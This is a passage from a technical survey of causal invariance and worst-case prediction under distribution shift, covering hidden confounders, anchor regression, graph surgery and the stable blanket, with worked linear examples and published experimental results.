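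Arjovsky's thesis contains a proof that also uses constants but identifies a single worst environment. It assumes that the set of possible covariate values is compact (for numerical covariates, closed and bounded) and that the parent predictor is continuous. Under these assumptions, it takes the parent predictor's risk to be largest at some point x̄. The worst environment for the parent predictor is then the one that sets all the covariates, including non-causes, to x̄. A rival with a smaller worst-case risk would have to do better in that environment. No rival can, because the covariates are constant there and so carry no information about Y, and the parent predictor already gives the mean of Y.

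The variance-formula argument above works even if no worst point exists, because it compares the predictors at every x before taking the supremum. It therefore covers unbounded covariates, such as those in the running example. Both proofs use the fact from step 2 that the non-causes cannot improve a prediction once they are constant or independent of everything else.

### Why every invariant set leads to the parent predictor

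Theorem 4 applies to any invariant set, and a problem can have several. But if all hard interventions are possible, every invariant set leads to the same predictor.

Let S be any set of covariates that is invariant throughout such a family. Under do(x), the covariates are constant, so the distribution of Y given X_S = x_S is the distribution of Y. The outcome's equation determines this distribution from the values of the parents in x, so the distribution's mean is the parent predictor's value at x. By invariance, the mean is also f_S(x_S), so f_S and the parent predictor agree at every x.

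The set S must also contain every parent, barring exact cancellations. If S omitted a parent, someone could change that parent while holding every covariate in S fixed, and invariance would require the distribution of Y to stay the same. This can happen only if the parent appears in the equation for Y without affecting Y's distribution. For example, let Y = X1 + X3·e, where X3 is either 1 or −1 and e has the same distribution as −e. Changing X3 then makes no difference to the distribution of Y, so X1 alone is invariant even though X3 is also a parent. The predictor is x1 whether or not S includes X3.

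An invariant set can contain covariates that are not parents. If X1 = X0 + v, then X0 and X1 together form an invariant set, but X0 adds nothing once X1 is known, so the best prediction is still x1.

Arjovsky proved a similar result for predictors that use any function of the covariates, called a representation, instead of a subset. If one predictor is optimal given that representation under every intervention, it must equal the parent predictor. To recover the parents themselves, Arjovsky assumes that each parent changes the mean of Y somewhere. This excludes cases such as Y = X1 + X3·e, where X3 affects the spread of Y but not its mean. Arjovsky also notes that other predictors may be invariant if only some interventions are possible.

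### Average error when the tasks vary at random

The minimax result gives no information about average error. Proposition 2 of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, described in the first section, addresses average error for a linear model with normal noise in which X2 = γY + u and γ varies at random from task to task.

The running example shows why pooling the data cannot beat the invariant predictor when γ has mean zero. If V is the variance of γ, the average error of a·x1 + b·x2 is then

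1 + (1 − a)² + (1 + 2V)·b²

No values of a and b bring this below 1, so x1 is the best linear predictor on average, even if fitting the pooled data would give different weights. When V = 1, the formula is the same as for the decoupled distribution. Averaging over tasks in which X2 rises with Y and tasks in which it falls with Y removes the correlation, much as decoupling does.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with two training tasks each, drawing the coefficients and most of the variances at random. The pooled predictor's error was systematically higher than the invariant predictor's, and it grew larger and more variable as the tasks became more diverse. The two methods converged as the variance of γ approached zero, because X2 then contained almost no information about Y in any task. The invariant predictor's expected error is the same in every task, so it does not vary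 with γ.

When γ has a nonzero mean, the proposition is weaker. For fixed training tasks, it shows that the invariant predictor does better on average if the variance of γ exceeds a threshold that depends on the mean and on the weights learned in training. The invariant predictor still need not be the best one on average. In the running example, if γ has mean 1 and variance 1, the predictor (3/4)·x1 + (1/4)·x2 has an average error of 0.75, compared with 1 for x1. Least squares on the pooled data approaches this predictor given enough training tasks from the same distribution. The second half of the proposition is therefore useful mainly when the training tasks are few or unrepresentative. Someone who has seen many representative tasks and cares about average error should give X2 some weight.

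### The yeast experiment

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also tested the approach on yeast gene activity data that Kemmeren and colleagues published in 2014. The data cover 6,170 genes and include 160 observational samples and 1,479 samples each with one known gene deleted. The observational samples served as one training task and the deletion samples as another.

The task was to predict the activity of one gene from the activity of the others, including after an experimenter had deleted one of the predictors. If the deleted gene is a cause of the target, the target's activity should change roughly as a regression predicts. If the two are correlated only because the target affects the deleted gene or something else affects both, the deletion may leave the target unchanged, and a regression that relies on the deleted gene will then predict the target's activity wrongly. The contrast is like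 that between X1 and X2 in the running example.

For each target, the researchers used the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, to choose ten predictor genes. They then took each of those ten for which a deletion sample existed and did the following:

1. They removed that sample from the training data.
2. They searched the subsets of the ten genes for those that appeared invariant across the two tasks, and kept the one with the smallest validation error.
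3. They predicted the target's activity in the removed sample.

They reported results for two groups of problems. In 39 causal problems, the deleted gene met a criterion from Peters and colleagues for being a cause of the target. In 269 non-causal problems, the deleted gene did not meet the criterion but was strongly correlated with the target. They chose strong correlations to make these problems harder.

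| Method | 39 causal problems | 269 non-causal problems |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on the pooled data, all ten genes | good | poor |
| Mean of the target, no predictors | poor | comparatively good |
| DICA | similar to the mean | similar to the mean |
| Estimated invariant subset | reasonable | reasonable |
| Regression with causal knowledge | comparable to the invariant subset | comparable to the invariant subset |

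DICA is an earlier method that looks for features whose distribution is similar across tasks. The regression with causal knowledge used all ten genes in the causal problems and left out the deleted gene in the non-causal ones. This requires information that a researcher would often lack. The invariant subset was the only method that did reasonably well in both groups without such information.

The box plots behind these comparisons omit outliers, but a minimax result concerns the largest errors. A more relevant measure, reported for the non-causal problems, is the number of target genes for which one method's squared error was more than τ times the other's. For every τ plotted, pooled regression had the larger error by this factor for more genes than the invariant subset did.

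This supports the prediction that non-causal covariates become unreliable after interventions, but it is not a direct test of the theorem. Each prediction concerned a single deletion sample, so the experiment could not measure the expected loss under any one intervention, let alone the supremum over all of them. The researchers also had to estimate the invariant subsets from only two tasks, and they had no independent record of which genes cause which. On another dataset, School, their method did no better or worse than pooling, and they suggest this may be because its tasks do not differ much.

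## Hidden causes, changed outcomes and bounded interventions: limits found from 2018 to 2024

If the tasks in the School data hardly differ, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest, an invariant predictor loses accuracy there by guarding against changes that do not occur. The theorem's family includes enormous changes to the covariates but none to the outcome's equation, whereas real shifts may be smaller and may alter that equation. If there is a hidden confounder, the parents may no longer form an invariant set.

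### A hidden confounder

Let H be a variable that nobody measures, and let

H ~ N(0, 1)

X = H + v

Y = X + H + e

where v and e are independent standard normal noise terms. X is the only covariate, and it is a parent of Y. The causal function, which gives X's own contribution to Y, is x. Its error is H + e, with mean square 2.

Least squares on the training data instead gives 1.5x, because X has variance 2 and its covariance with Y is 3. The error is (H − v)/2 + e, with mean square 1.5. The regression does better because H tends to be high when X is high, and a high H raises Y further.

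Suppose someone randomizes X by drawing it independently of H, with mean zero and variance t². The predictor 1.5x then has error H + e − X/2, with mean square 2 + t²/4. If someone instead shifts X, so that X = H + v + d, the mean square is 1.5 + d²/4. The causal function's error is H + e in both cases.

| Intervention on X | Error of 1.5x | Error of x |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 2 |
| shift by 1 | 1.75 | 2 |
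| shift by 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| shift by 4 | 5.5 | 2 |
| randomized, variance 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| randomized, variance 8 | 4 | 2 |

So the causal function does worse than the regression whenever d² < 2, but does better by at least t²/4 once X is random. In the insurer example, where caution is the hidden variable, a law requiring the same safety features in every car would break the link between caution and features, but a discount that led every driver to add one more feature would keep it, since cautious drivers would still have more features.

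The three-step proof fails at step 2 here. With X as the only covariate, there is nothing to decouple, and the step requires the causal function to be the conditional mean of Y given X. This holds when X is randomized. When X is shifted by d, the conditional mean is 1.5x − d/2, so another predictor could do better.

Hidden confounding also makes the causal function hard to learn. A model with no hidden variable, in which X has variance 2 and Y = 1.5X plus independent noise of variance 1.5, gives the same joint distribution of X and Y as the confounded model, so the two cannot be distinguished with any amount of training data on X and Y. If someone randomizes X, the better predictor is the causal function, which is x in the confounded model and 1.5x in the other. Christiansen and colleagues point out that this problem is general in linear models with normal noise and a single covariate.

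### Which interventions restore the result

The causal function is minimax if the family contains even one intervention that removes confounding (see the previous section). For example, if the family contains only the training distribution and the randomization with variance 2, the worst-case risk is 2 for the causal function and 2.5 for 1.5x. The theorem's conclusion can therefore hold despite a hidden confounder, but fitting a regression to the training data will not recover the causal function.

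Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention "confounding-preserving" if the hidden variable enters the new equation for X only through the same term as before. Shifts are of this kind. When a family contains nothing else, the causal function is generally not minimax. A predictor with slope 1 + w has the error

1 + (1 − w)² + w²(1 + d²)

under a shift by d. If shifts never exceed 1 in either direction, the best slope is 4/3, with a worst-case risk of about 1.67, compared with 2 for the causal function. If shifts can be of any size, their result on unbounded variability applies, and the causal function is again the only linear minimax predictor.

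They also bound how far a better predictor can be from the causal function. Suppose that g has a worst-case risk no higher than that of the causal function f, and let ξ be the total noise in Y, here H + e. In the risk formula of the previous section, the term E[(f(X) − g(X))²] must then be no larger than the gain from the term involving ξ. That gain is at most twice the square root of E[ξ²]·E[(f(X) − g(X))²]. Rearranging gives

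E[(f(X) − g(X))²] ≤ 4·E[ξ²]

under every intervention in the family. Weak noise therefore leaves little to gain by departing from the causal function.

Anyone who departs from the causal function relies on having described the interventions correctly. Christiansen and colleagues proved that a minimax predictor for an assumed family of interventions does at least as well as the causal function, in the worst case, on any smaller family contained in it. The predictor can do worse than the causal function if the true family extends beyond the assumed one. The slope of 4/3, chosen for shifts up to 1, beats the causal function until the shift passes 2. At a shift of 5, its error is 4.33. A mistake about the kind of intervention can matter more than a mistake about its size. If someone randomizes X, the slope of 4/3 does worse than the causal function for every positive variance.

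Some interventions make the minimax problem unsolvable from training data even when the causal function is known. Suppose X = h + v and Y = X + h + e, where h is standard normal and the hidden variable is H = σh. The training distribution is the same for every σ. If an intervention sets X equal to H, a predictor with slope 1 + w has error 1 + (1 − wσ)². With w = 0.5, the error is 1 when σ = 2 but 17 when σ = 10. The causal function (w = 0) has error 2 in both cases. It is not optimal for either σ, but Christiansen and colleagues showed that in a model of this type every other linear predictor can be arbitrarily far from optimal.

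### A change in the outcome's own equation

Suppose that in the running example the outcome's equation becomes Y = X1 + e + d, while X2 = Y + u stays the same. The parent predictor is now off by e + d, so its mean squared error is 1 + d². The predictor (x1 + x2)/2 is off by (e + d − u)/2, with mean square 0.5 + d²/4. The predictor x2, with a weight of 1, is off by −u whatever d is.

| Shift in the equation for Y | Error of x1 | Error of (x1 + x2)/2 | Error of x2 |
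|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 17 | 4.5 | 1 |

The theorem does not apply here because no subset of the covariates is invariant. Given X1, for example, the mean of Y is x1 + d. If d can be of any size, a linear predictor has finite worst-case risk only if it gives x2 a weight of 1. Adding a·x1 to x2 then raises the error from 1 to 1 + a², so the minimax linear predictor is x2 alone, which uses the effect and ignores the cause. This can happen when a disease becomes more common at every level of the known risk factors, for unmeasured reasons, but still produces its usual symptoms.

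A shift in a hidden confounder causes a similar problem. In the confounded example, raising H by t gives the causal function an error of 2 + t², compared with 1.5 + t²/4 for the regression, so the causal function is worse for every t. The slope whose error does not change with t is 2, because Y − 2X equals e − v, which does not contain H.

In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) give an example of this kind in which the analyst knows the true causal coefficient. Predicting with it was worse than ordinary least squares at every size of shift in the hidden variable. They conclude that predicting from direct causal effects protects against interventions on the covariates but is less stable when the outcome or a hidden variable shifts.

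Non-causal covariates can help in such cases because they carry information about the hidden variable. Suppose we also measure Z = H + z, where z is another standard normal noise term and Z has no effect on Y. The average (X + Z)/2 estimates H plus any shift in it. Adding this estimate to X leaves an error of e − (v + z)/2, with mean square 1.5 for every t. A rule that uses only causes would leave out Z and do worse.

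### Interventions of limited strength

Step 1 of the proof can fail when the interventions are bounded, even if the outcome's equation stays the same. In the running example, X2 becomes Y + u + d, where d can be anything between −b and b. X1 is still an invariant set, but the shifted X2 always contains Y, so the decoupled distribution is outside the family.

The best linear predictor can be worked out directly. Give x2 the weight w and x1 the weight 1 − w, which cancels X1 from the error:

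Y − (1 − w)X1 − wX2 = (1 − w)e − wu − wd

The mean square is (1 − w)² + w²(1 + d²), and its largest value over the permitted shifts is

(1 − w)² + w²(1 + b²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 1/(2 + b²). Substituting this back gives a worst-case risk of 1 − 1/(2 + b²).

| Largest shift b | Best weight on x2 | Its worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of (x1 + x2)/2 | Worst-case risk of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
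| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.944 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 25.5 | 1 |

With b = 0, nobody can intervene on X2 and least squares is optimal. As b grows, the best predictor approaches the parent predictor, x1, and its worst-case risk approaches that of x1. The parent predictor is never minimax for a finite b, but by b = 4 its worst-case risk is less than 6 percent above the best predictor's. Nonlinear predictors might do slightly better when d is strictly bounded. If instead the shift may be random, independent of the other noise, with a mean square of at most b², no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the one in the table, because that predictor is the conditional mean when the shift is normal with variance b².

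The penalty for underestimating b is moderate at first. A predictor tuned to b outperforms x1 until d² exceeds 2 + 2b², so one tuned to b = 2 does better up to a shift of about 3.16.

### Anchor regression and its extensions

This calculation needed the structural equations, which an analyst usually does not have. Anchor regression gets the same answer from data. It uses an anchor A, an observed variable that influences the system from outside, such as an indicator of which laboratory batch or time period a case came from. For each candidate predictor, it splits the error into the part that A predicts linearly and the rest, and minimizes

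(mean square of the rest) + γ·(mean square of the part predicted by A)

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalizes errors that vary systematically with the anchor.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that in linear models this penalized error equals the worst-case risk over shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, with strength set by γ. To see this in the running example, let X2 = Y + u + A, where A is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The part of the error that A predicts is −wA, with mean square w², and the criterion becomes

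(1 − w)² + w² + γw²

This is the expression for bounded shifts with γ = b². If the anchor acts on the outcome instead, so that Y = X1 + e + A and X2 = Y + u, the same procedure gives x2 the weight (1 + γ)/(2 + γ). The procedure therefore relies more on X2, the effect of Y, as γ grows, and the analyst never has to specify which equation the anchor changed. The procedure uses causal knowledge only in assuming that future shifts will be similar in direction to those the anchor has already produced.

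In their main example, an anchor A shifts X, and a hidden variable H affects both X and Y: X = A + H + v and Y = X + 2H + e. They compare predictors after a new shift of 1.8 in X. The equations imply the following slopes and errors.

| Predictor | Slope on x | Error at a shift of 1.8 | Better than the causal function up to a shift of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the anchor's influence (γ = 0) | 2 | 6.24 | 1.41 |
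| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 4.66 | 2 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.29 | 3.46 |
| Causal function (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5 | |

Instrumental-variable regression also gives the result in the last row. This older method recovers a causal effect using a variable that affects the outcome only through the covariate and is independent of the hidden confounder. When the anchor meets those conditions and moves the covariates in enough directions, the anchor regression solution changes from least squares to the causal function as γ increases. Otherwise, the causal function may be impossible to identify, but the guarantee for bounded shifts still holds.

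Econometricians had been using the same family of formulas, called K-class estimators, to estimate causal effects since the 1950s. *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) made the connection explicit and showed that these estimators are robust to bounded interventions on variables outside the system.

Anchor regression learns only from changes in averages. Suppose that in a second environment X2 receives a random shift with mean zero and variance 1. The environments then have the same means, the anchor predicts none of the error, and every γ gives the pooled least-squares weight of 0.4 on x2. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, proposed a method called DRIG that also uses changes in variance. It takes the environment with the smallest error as a reference and minimizes

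(error in the reference) + γ·(average excess error over all environments)

With equal weight on the two environments, the average excess is w²/2, so the best weight on x2 is 1/(2 + γ/2). This is the bounded-shift solution with b² = γ/2. Their general theorem is that, for linear models, DRIG minimizes the worst-case risk over all noise distributions whose second moments stay within a limit. The limit is the second moments in the reference environment plus γ times the average extra variability seen in training. This extra variability may affect the outcome and hidden variables as well as the covariates.

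One example in the DRIG paper has a single confounded covariate and test shifts whose mean square is 1.25α. The causal coefficient has an error of 1 for every α. The paper's equations imply that least squares on the reference environment has a lower error only when α is below 0.8, while DRIG with γ = 5 has a lower error until α reaches about 5.8. In a second example, the interventions also act on Y. The causal coefficient's error then rises with the strength of the interventions, and DRIG performs clearly better than all the alternatives.

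Both methods leave the user to choose γ unless some data from the test distribution are available. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this is much like choosing a radius in methods that guard against every distribution within some distance of the training one, although here the training environments determine the shape of the family of distributions. *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients* (Kennerberg and Wit, 2023) extended the approach to equations with random coefficients, again allowing shifts in the outcome. Guarantees for bounded shifts otherwise covered only linear models until *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) addressed nonlinear ones.

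### Do causal predictors transfer better in practice?

Whether the parent predictor is worth using depends on what real shifts look like. Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) examined this on 16 tabular classification tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset has natural domains. For example, the diabetes task is to predict who has a diagnosis, and the domains are racial groups.

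They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features of each task. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the outcome, which has no plausible influence on them. The larger "arguably causal" set adds features whose influence is uncertain or may run both ways. For diabetes, the causal set has 4 of the 25 features, including education and former smoking, and the arguably causal set has 17, including obesity and diet. Six more, such as hypertension, are anti-causal, meaning that diabetes affects them.

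For each set of features, they trained a wide range of models, about 42,000 in all, and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. They then measured accuracy in the new domain and calculated the shift gap, the change in accuracy from the training domains to the new one.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| All features had the best accuracy in both old and new domains, up to error bars | 16 of 16 tasks |
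| All features had a significantly smaller drop in accuracy than causal features | 7 of 16 |
| Models using causal features essentially predicted the most common answer | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain | 5 of 5 |
| Special-purpose causal methods improved on standard models with arguably causal features | 0 of 8 |

The result did not depend on any single classification. Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, removing or adding features one at a time and trying 500 random subsets per task. Some subsets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. All of those subsets left out the skill the question tests, which is about as clear a cause as any in the study.

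These results do not contradict the minimax theorem, as Nastl and Hardt note. The theorem compares worst-case risks over a family of distributions, while the study measured accuracy in particular new domains. In the running example, (x1 + x2)/2 beats x1 whenever the shift in X2 is below 1.41, or about four-fifths of that covariate's standard deviation in training. But the study is good evidence against a common practical reading of the theorem, that causal features are safer whenever the domain changes. If these shifts had resembled unbounded interventions on the effects of the outcome, adding anti-causal features should have reduced accuracy in the new domains. Those features were not perfectly stable, since models using them alone did extremely badly in the new domain in two of the five tasks.

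Mild interventions are only one possible explanation. A shift in the outcome's own equation would also favor using all the features, and in the running example it does so however strong the shift is. Nastl and Hardt mention a case from social science in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less so in California. The causal relation itself differs between the two states, which violates the theorem's premise regardless of how strong the other changes are.

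Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, found support for this second explanation in the study's appendix. In three datasets with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature predictors, many features labeled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had some of the largest changes in their relation to the outcome, while many non-causal features had almost none. They infer that the labels were wrong or that there were hidden confounders. Incomplete sets of causes, which need not be invariant, could produce the same pattern. In any of these cases, the study compared all features with a set that was not invariant, so it did not test the theorem's parent predictor.

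Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which the relation between the outcome and the non-causal features reverses at test time, and the causal predictor performs better. This shows that a large enough change can reverse the ranking, which was not in dispute. Nastl and Hardt argue that advocates of causal methods bear the burden of producing real benchmarks where those methods succeed. They name two candidates from earlier research: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

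A few labeled cases from the new domain can reduce the dependence on such assumptions. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression with plentiful training data and a list of feature sets that might be invariant. They proved that the number of labeled cases needed to exploit the best set scales inversely with the gap in error between it and the others, and that no algorithm can do substantially better. Large shifts tend to widen this gap. In the running example, the errors of x1 and (x1 + x2)/2 differ by 3.5 when X2 shifts by 4, but by only about 0.06 when it shifts by 1.5. Telling them apart under the smaller shift would take roughly 56 times as many labeled cases, although choosing the wrong one would also add very little error.

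## When some covariates cannot be intervened on: results from 2018 to 2026

Labeled cases from the new domain can help us choose between x1 and (x1 + x2)/2, and so can knowing which covariates people can change. Suppose that in the running example people can intervene on X1 but not on X2, so that X2 = Y + u always holds. The error of (x1 + x2)/2 is then 0.5 under every possible intervention, so its worst-case risk is 0.5. The parent predictor, x1, still has a worst-case risk of 1, so it is no longer minimax.

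This is consistent with the theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, because X1 alone and X1 with X2 are now both invariant sets, and the theorem applies to each over a different test family. The family for X1 alone includes X2 = −Y + u and X2 as pure noise, neither of which can occur if X2 is protected. The family for X1 with X2 contains every density in which Y has its training distribution given both covariates. Kühne and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore does not determine which invariant set to use, and that an invariant predictor may guard against shifts that cannot happen. Step 1 of the proof fails for X1 alone because no intervention on X1 can make X2 independent of Y.

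In credit scoring, applicants can change some non-causal covariates but not others. US credit records include card accounts that an applicant may use without being liable for the charges. Kühne and colleagues describe companies that sell applicants a place on a stranger's well-kept account, which improves the record but does not change how the applicant repays. They cite an estimate that one such account moves 28 percent of "subprime" borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment. In 2007 the scoring company FICO said its next model would ignore these accounts, but it reduced their weight instead after warnings that ignoring them might violate lending rules. Leaving them out does not significantly change accuracy overall, but significantly reduces it for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own. A lender that also dropped the non-causal covariates that applicants cannot change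 would lose accuracy without gaining any protection against manipulation.

### Graph surgery

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, proposed a method that starts from a causal diagram in which the analyst marks the mechanisms that may change. Their example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data do not record, raises the risk of cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Prescribing policies vary between hospitals, but the effects of cancer and aspirin on pain do not.

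The only invariant set of covariates here is the empty one, which gives every patient the same predicted risk. Aspirin use helps predict smoking, and therefore cancer, but how well it does so depends on the hospital's policy. Using chest pain alone has the same problem, because aspirin affects pain.

Graph surgery instead predicts as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use, from outside, to the value it actually has. For cancer T, chest pain C and aspirin use A, the predicted probability of T is proportional to

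P(T) · P(C | T, A)

The formula includes aspirin's effect on pain but not the association between aspirin use and smoking, so it is the same under every prescribing policy.

In the running example, graph surgery gives the right predictor whichever covariate is protected. If only X1 may change, the distribution of Y is proportional to P(Y | x1) · P(x2 | Y), and its mean is (x1 + x2)/2. If X2 may change, graph surgery removes the factor P(x2 | Y), and the mean is x1.

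Larger problems may have several such predictors, because the analyst can condition on all the other covariates or only some of them. Hidden variables can make some of these predictors impossible to compute from the training data. From the rest, Subbaswamy and colleagues choose the one with the smallest error on held-out data from the training domain.

### More stable information can raise the worst-case risk

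*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* examined whether this is the right way to choose. It calls a covariate mutable if its mechanism may change and stable otherwise. It proved that the surgery predictor using all the stable covariates has the smallest worst-case risk among surgery predictors if no stable covariate is both a direct effect of Y and a descendant of a mutable direct effect of Y. Under this condition, the surgery formula reduces to an ordinary conditional distribution, and the 2018 proof applies.

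When this condition fails, using less of the stable information can be safer. The smallest case has a mutable effect M of the outcome Y and a stable covariate Z that depends on both Y and M. The paper's numerical check of this claim must be wrong, because it reports an average of squared probabilities as 994, and such an average cannot exceed 1. But Kühne and colleagues constructed an example with the same causal graph in which using less of the stable information is safer.

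In the paper's example, Y is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and M is 0 or 1. When M = 1, Z is 1 if Y is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. When M = 0, Z is a coin flip. The surgery predictor that uses Z predicts 0 when M = 0. When M = 1, it predicts −1 if Z = 0 and 0.5 if Z = 1, because Y would be equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the latter case if M had been set without regard to Y. The alternative predictor ignores both covariates and always predicts 0.

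| Mechanism for M | Error using M and Z | Error of always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training: M = 1 with probability 3/4 if Y is −1 or 1, and 1/4 if Y is 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| M = 1 exactly when Y = 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| M = 0 always | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Choosing by training error selects the predictor that uses Z, even though its worst-case risk is larger. In the second row, M = 1 implies that Y is 0, but the surgery predictor still predicts 0.5. The example does not satisfy the assumptions of Subbaswamy and colleagues' optimality theorems, so it does not contradict them.

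*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* therefore estimates the worst-case risk of each candidate subset directly. It trains a neural network to maximize the candidate's error by setting the mutable covariates as functions of their causes. To save time, it groups subsets that must have the same worst-case risk and evaluates only one from each group.

The researchers tried this on data from an Alzheimer's study, predicting a score for how well patients manage everyday activities. The covariates included the volumes of 22 brain regions. They divided the patients into seven age groups and, in each of three random splits, trained on four groups and tested on the other three. Their estimated causal graph violated the condition above. Grouping equivalent subsets reduced the number of subsets to search from about 33.6 million to 25,307, and the estimated training time from 6.4 years to 42 hours.

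| Method | Largest mean squared error in a held-out age group |
|---|---|
| All covariates | 1.399 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 1.176 |
| Invariant subset with the smallest validation error | 1.165 |
| Graph surgery, chosen by validation error | 1.069 |
| Graph surgery, chosen by estimated worst-case risk | 0.890 |

Among the surgery predictors, those with lower validation error tended to have a higher maximum error in the held-out groups, so the usual practice of selecting the model with the lowest validation error worked poorly here. The evidence is limited, because each maximum covers only three age groups and three of the seven groups had fewer than 60 patients.

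### The stable blanket

*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) took a simpler approach that uses only ordinary regressions on subsets of the covariates. It builds on the Markov blanket of Y, which consists of Y's parents, its direct effects and the other parents of those effects. Within any one distribution, no other covariate adds information about Y once these are known. The other parents matter because they help interpret the effects. For instance, if X2 were Y + X3 + u, knowing X3 would make X2 a better guide to Y.

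The stable blanket is the part of the Markov blanket that remains after the following steps:

1. Find the direct effects of Y on which someone may intervene.
2. Remove them and all their descendants, which Kühne and colleagues call forbidden.
3. Keep Y's parents, its remaining direct effects and the other parents of those effects.

The stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket if no covariate can be intervened on, and only the outcome's parents if every covariate can be. In the running example, it contains X1 and X2 if X2 is protected from intervention, and only X1 otherwise.

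Pfister and colleagues proved that, among all sets of covariates that give Y the same conditional mean in every environment, the stable blanket has the smallest average error. They also showed that, in linear models, least squares on pooled data approaches the same predictor as the training interventions get stronger. If the shifts to X2 have variance V across the training environments, the pooled regression gives X2 a weight of 1/(2 + V), which goes to zero as V grows. With weaker training shifts, least squares still relies on X2 and can fail under a larger shift.

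Kühne and colleagues strengthened the result on average error. They proved that no predictor that avoids the forbidden descendants has a smaller error than the stable-blanket predictor in any environment. Since the parents are never forbidden, the parent predictor cannot do better in any of them.

The parent predictor can still be the better choice when people respond to the predictor, as the insurer's customers do, because the two predictors may provoke different responses. Kühne and colleagues ruled this out for people who want to maximize the error, and for people who want a low (or high) average prediction and may incur a penalty for changing their covariates. They found a counterexample with two environments for people who instead want to keep the average squared prediction small. In the first environment, both predictors have an error of 1/4. In the second, the parent predictor has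 an error of 2/9 and the stable-blanket predictor has zero error. These people choose the second environment when facing the parent predictor but the first when facing the stable-blanket predictor, so the parent predictor ends up with the smaller error, 2/9 against 1/4.

### When the stable blanket is minimax

These comparisons leave out predictors that use forbidden descendants, and one of those might have a lower worst-case risk. Theorem 5 of Kühne and colleagues gives two assumptions, either of which rules this out.

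**Assumption A1.** For every distribution Q in the test family, the family also contains a distribution P such that

- the covariates in the stable blanket have the same joint distribution under P as under Q, and
- under P, the forbidden descendants carry no information about Y beyond what the other covariates provide.

**Assumption A2.** If a direct effect of Y is manipulable, so is every direct effect of Y that descends from it. For every Q, the family also contains the distribution obtained by replacing all the manipulable direct effects of Y with independent noise and keeping every other equation as it was under Q.

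A2 implies A1. Under either assumption, no measurable predictor has a smaller worst-case risk than the stable-blanket predictor. ("Measurable" excludes only functions too irregular to have a well-defined expected loss.) The first sentence of A2 is equivalent to the graphical condition in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, but that paper compared only surgery predictors.

The proof has the same three steps as the proof of 2018:

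1. A1 supplies the distribution P, which takes the place of the decoupled distribution.
2. Under P, the forbidden descendants add nothing, so the mean of Y given all the covariates is the stable-blanket prediction. No predictor can have a smaller risk under P.
3. Because the stable blanket is invariant and its covariates have the same distribution under P and Q, its predictor has the same risk under both.

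The conclusion then follows as it did in 2018.

A1 is weaker than full decoupling. In the running example with X2 open to intervention, X2 could equal X1 plus independent noise under P. X2 would then still depend on X1 but give no information about Y beyond what X1 gives. A1 also does not require intervening on the parents. In the earlier example where X0 causes X1, the original proof required breaking the link between them, but under A1 the link can remain because X0 is not a descendant of Y.

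If X2 is protected, there are no forbidden descendants, and P can be Q. The theorem then confirms that (x1 + x2)/2 is minimax, with a worst-case risk of 0.5.

Bounded shifts in X2 violate A1, just as they break step 1 of the original proof. Kühne and colleagues also proved that the family need not contain P if it contains distributions whose effect comes arbitrarily close to that of P. For example, random normal shifts in X2 are enough if their variance can be arbitrarily large.

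### A protected effect below a manipulable one

The graphical part of A2 excludes cases such as Example 7 of Kühne and colleagues. The arrows are the same as in the example with M and Z above, but Y is now a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. Interventions can make M, which is also 0 or 1, depend on Y in any way, but they cannot change the mechanism for Z. If M = 0, Z equals Y. If M = 1, Z differs from Y with probability p, here 0.1, and these errors are independent of Y and M.

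Both M and Z are forbidden and Y has no parents, so the stable blanket is empty. Its predictor is always 1/2, with a squared error of 0.25 in every environment.

Now consider a predictor that uses both covariates:

- If M = 0, predict Z.
- If M = 1, predict 0.9 when Z = 1 and 0.1 when Z = 0.

When M = 0, it makes no error. When M = 1, its expected squared error is

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

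Its risk is therefore 0.09 times the probability that M = 1, so it never exceeds 0.09, however M depends on Y. If someone sets M to 1 in every case, the variance of Y given Z is 0.09, so no predictor can have a lower worst-case risk.

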